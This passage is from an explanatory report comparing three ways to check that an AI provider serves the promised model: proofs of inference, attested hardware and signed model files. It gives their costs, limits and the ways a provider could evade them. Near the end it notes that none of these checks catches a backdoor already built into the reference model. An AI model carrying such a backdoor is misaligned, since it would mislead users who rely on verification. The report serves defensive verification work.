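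Proving times are now short enough for models of a useful size. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved an inference of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes as a single-core figure. The time for zkLLM, an earlier system, comes from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg gives the other two times, one of them from a second-hand account of FlashProve, a system built at Anthropic.

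| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One inference | Under 25 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3 8B | One token | 150 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 401 billion weights per token | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
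| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

Solberg estimates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, but the hardware and the proved statements differ too much to rank the systems.

Proving an answer still costs far more than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its serving program takes to process the same tokens. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a 4,096-token request costs about 0.13 cents to answer and 6.4 cents to prove. The proof takes up 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. That size and checking time are acceptable for an auditor but too great for a proof to accompany every chat message.

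A provider could save money by proving only some of its answers. It would first commit to all of them, and an auditor would then choose one in 100 at random for it to prove. If each proof cost 50 times as much as inference, this would raise the provider's computing bill by about half. Each proof would show almost with certainty whether the right model produced that answer, so by the formula for partial substitution, 30 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model for a tenth of its answers.

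Commercial claims are harder to assess. Attestable launched in August 2026 with published figures for proofs of inference, but noze found that outsiders could not repeat the measurements and that the launch materials did not name the proof system.

### The proved model may differ from the served model

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, but ordinary language-model servers round differently from run to run. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step, and the provider has to serve that version instead of the original.

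Replacing the 16-bit model with a whole-number version changes the answers noticeably. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, however, scores on a general-knowledge and a mathematics benchmark stayed within 1.7 points of the original. The whole-number version is itself a quantised copy, with 8-bit inputs to its matrix products, so the proof would cover that copy and not the published 16-bit model a customer might have wanted.

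Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider that keeps its normal server can't prove an honest answer when the two versions disagree. Song proposes recording the values inside the normal server and proving randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. The commitment would also cover hidden system prompts, so a change like the one made to Grok would need a new public commitment.

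Because Song's method checks only samples, a provider using the default settings could get almost half of the calculation behind an answer wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that common forms of cheating exceed even the default limit, because quantising the whole model or routing a request to a cheaper one affects nearly every piece of the calculation. That seems right for most providers trying to save money. But proving has been slow so far, and a complete proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

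Closed models need proofs that also hide the weights. Sable's proofs don't hide them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a model's weights. FlashProve does hide the weights, but Solberg says that its default proof checks only one token and that it does not check the random draw a model normally uses to pick its words. Solberg built a competing system, so Anthropic might describe these limits differently.

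Users who accept a weaker guarantee can use checks that need much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check in which the provider commits to the values inside the network and then reveals those along a path through it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model. The check's security depends partly on an assumption about how well these values distinguish one model from another, which a determined cheat might find a way around.

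### What attested hardware signs

Attestation replaces the mathematics with trust in a chip. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a language-model service on it:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer whose memory the provider's other software can't read or alter. A GPU with a similar protected mode joins it over a secure channel.
2. The processor hashes the machine's core software and start-up settings. The result is called the measurement.
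3. The start-up software checks the disk that holds the inference program against an expected hash. That hash is one of the start-up settings, so a provider that alters the disk has to alter the settings too, which changes the measurement.
4. The inference program hashes the weights when it loads them.
5. The program creates a cryptographic key that identifies it and protects its connections with users.
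6. The processor signs a report containing the measurement. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with a published value, and confirms that the connection uses the program's key.

Here the same program hashes the weights and answers the requests, unlike with a plain file hash. The key in step 5 stops the provider from showing one machine's report while a different machine replies. The inference program has to be open source, because a user who can't read it doesn't know whether it checks the weights.

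For a model with public weights, anyone can calculate the hash that the program should find. The owner of a private model can do the same with the reference copy, without sharing the weights. A customer of a closed model can learn only whether the hash has changed since an earlier check, but this would still reveal an unannounced replacement of the weights under the same model name.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, with the protection on and off.

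| Measurement | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.23% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.18% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −2.88% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which would need about 3% more GPUs to do the same work. Users would hardly notice an extra 11 milliseconds. But these figures come from one test of a small model on one GPU. A model spread over several GPUs might slow down more because data has to pass between them.

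Attested services are already in use. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. A device sends data only to servers that attest that they are running software listed in a public log. In August 2026, noze described hardware attestation as available to other buyers, within the limits the chip's maker declares.

### What attestation leaves open

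Those limits matter because a dishonest provider has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks on such hardware, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist them. Nvidia's declared scope for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. Attestation therefore protects a customer much better against a careless provider, a corrupt employee without physical access to the machines, or an outside intruder than against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.

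Song notes that the method is also limited to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which run some large models.

The report also covers only what the machine loaded, so it can't show whether each answer is right. If a bit later flips in the GPU's memory, the measurement stays the same, whereas a proof would fail because the answer no longer follows from the committed weights. A fault in the measured program would also go undetected. With the chat-template fault in vLLM, every host running the affected version would have shown a correct measurement and still returned poor tool calls. Customers could at least have learned from the measurement which version to test for themselves.

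Neither a proof nor an attestation helps if the reference model already contains a backdoor, since both confirm that the provider runs it faithfully.

### Signed model files

Model signing protects a model's files on their way to the server. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for this. The publisher uses it to hash every file in the model and sign a list of the hashes. The recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

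The signature provides what a hash does and also identifies the publisher. In Unit 42's demonstration with abandoned Hugging Face accounts, the attacker could put a new model at the old path but could not sign it with the previous holder's key. However, the pipeline would have to accept only the previous holder's signature, because the attacker could add a valid signature of their own.

A signature, like a file hash, protects the weights only until the server loads them, so it can't stop a provider from serving a compressed copy. But signing works well with attestation. If the measured inference program loads only weights signed by the publisher, a customer can trace the model from the publisher to the machine that answers queries.

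| | Proof of inference | Attestation | Model signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has to trust | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The chip makers, the published code and the physical security of the machine | The signer, and whoever checks the signature |
| What it covers | Each answer that comes with a proof | The code and weights loaded on the machine that answers | The model's files in transit and storage |
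| Computing cost | 41 to 50 times the cost of inference for Sable | 3% to 15% less output in one test of a small model | Hashing the files and checking a signature |
| Provider's cooperation | Needed for every proof, and often a special version of the model | Needed, along with suitable hardware and an open inference program | Needed for the check at loading |
| Use for closed models | Possible if the proof hides the weights | Shows customers that the hash stays the same, and lets owners compare it with their own | Protects deliveries between owner and provider, but customers can't check it |
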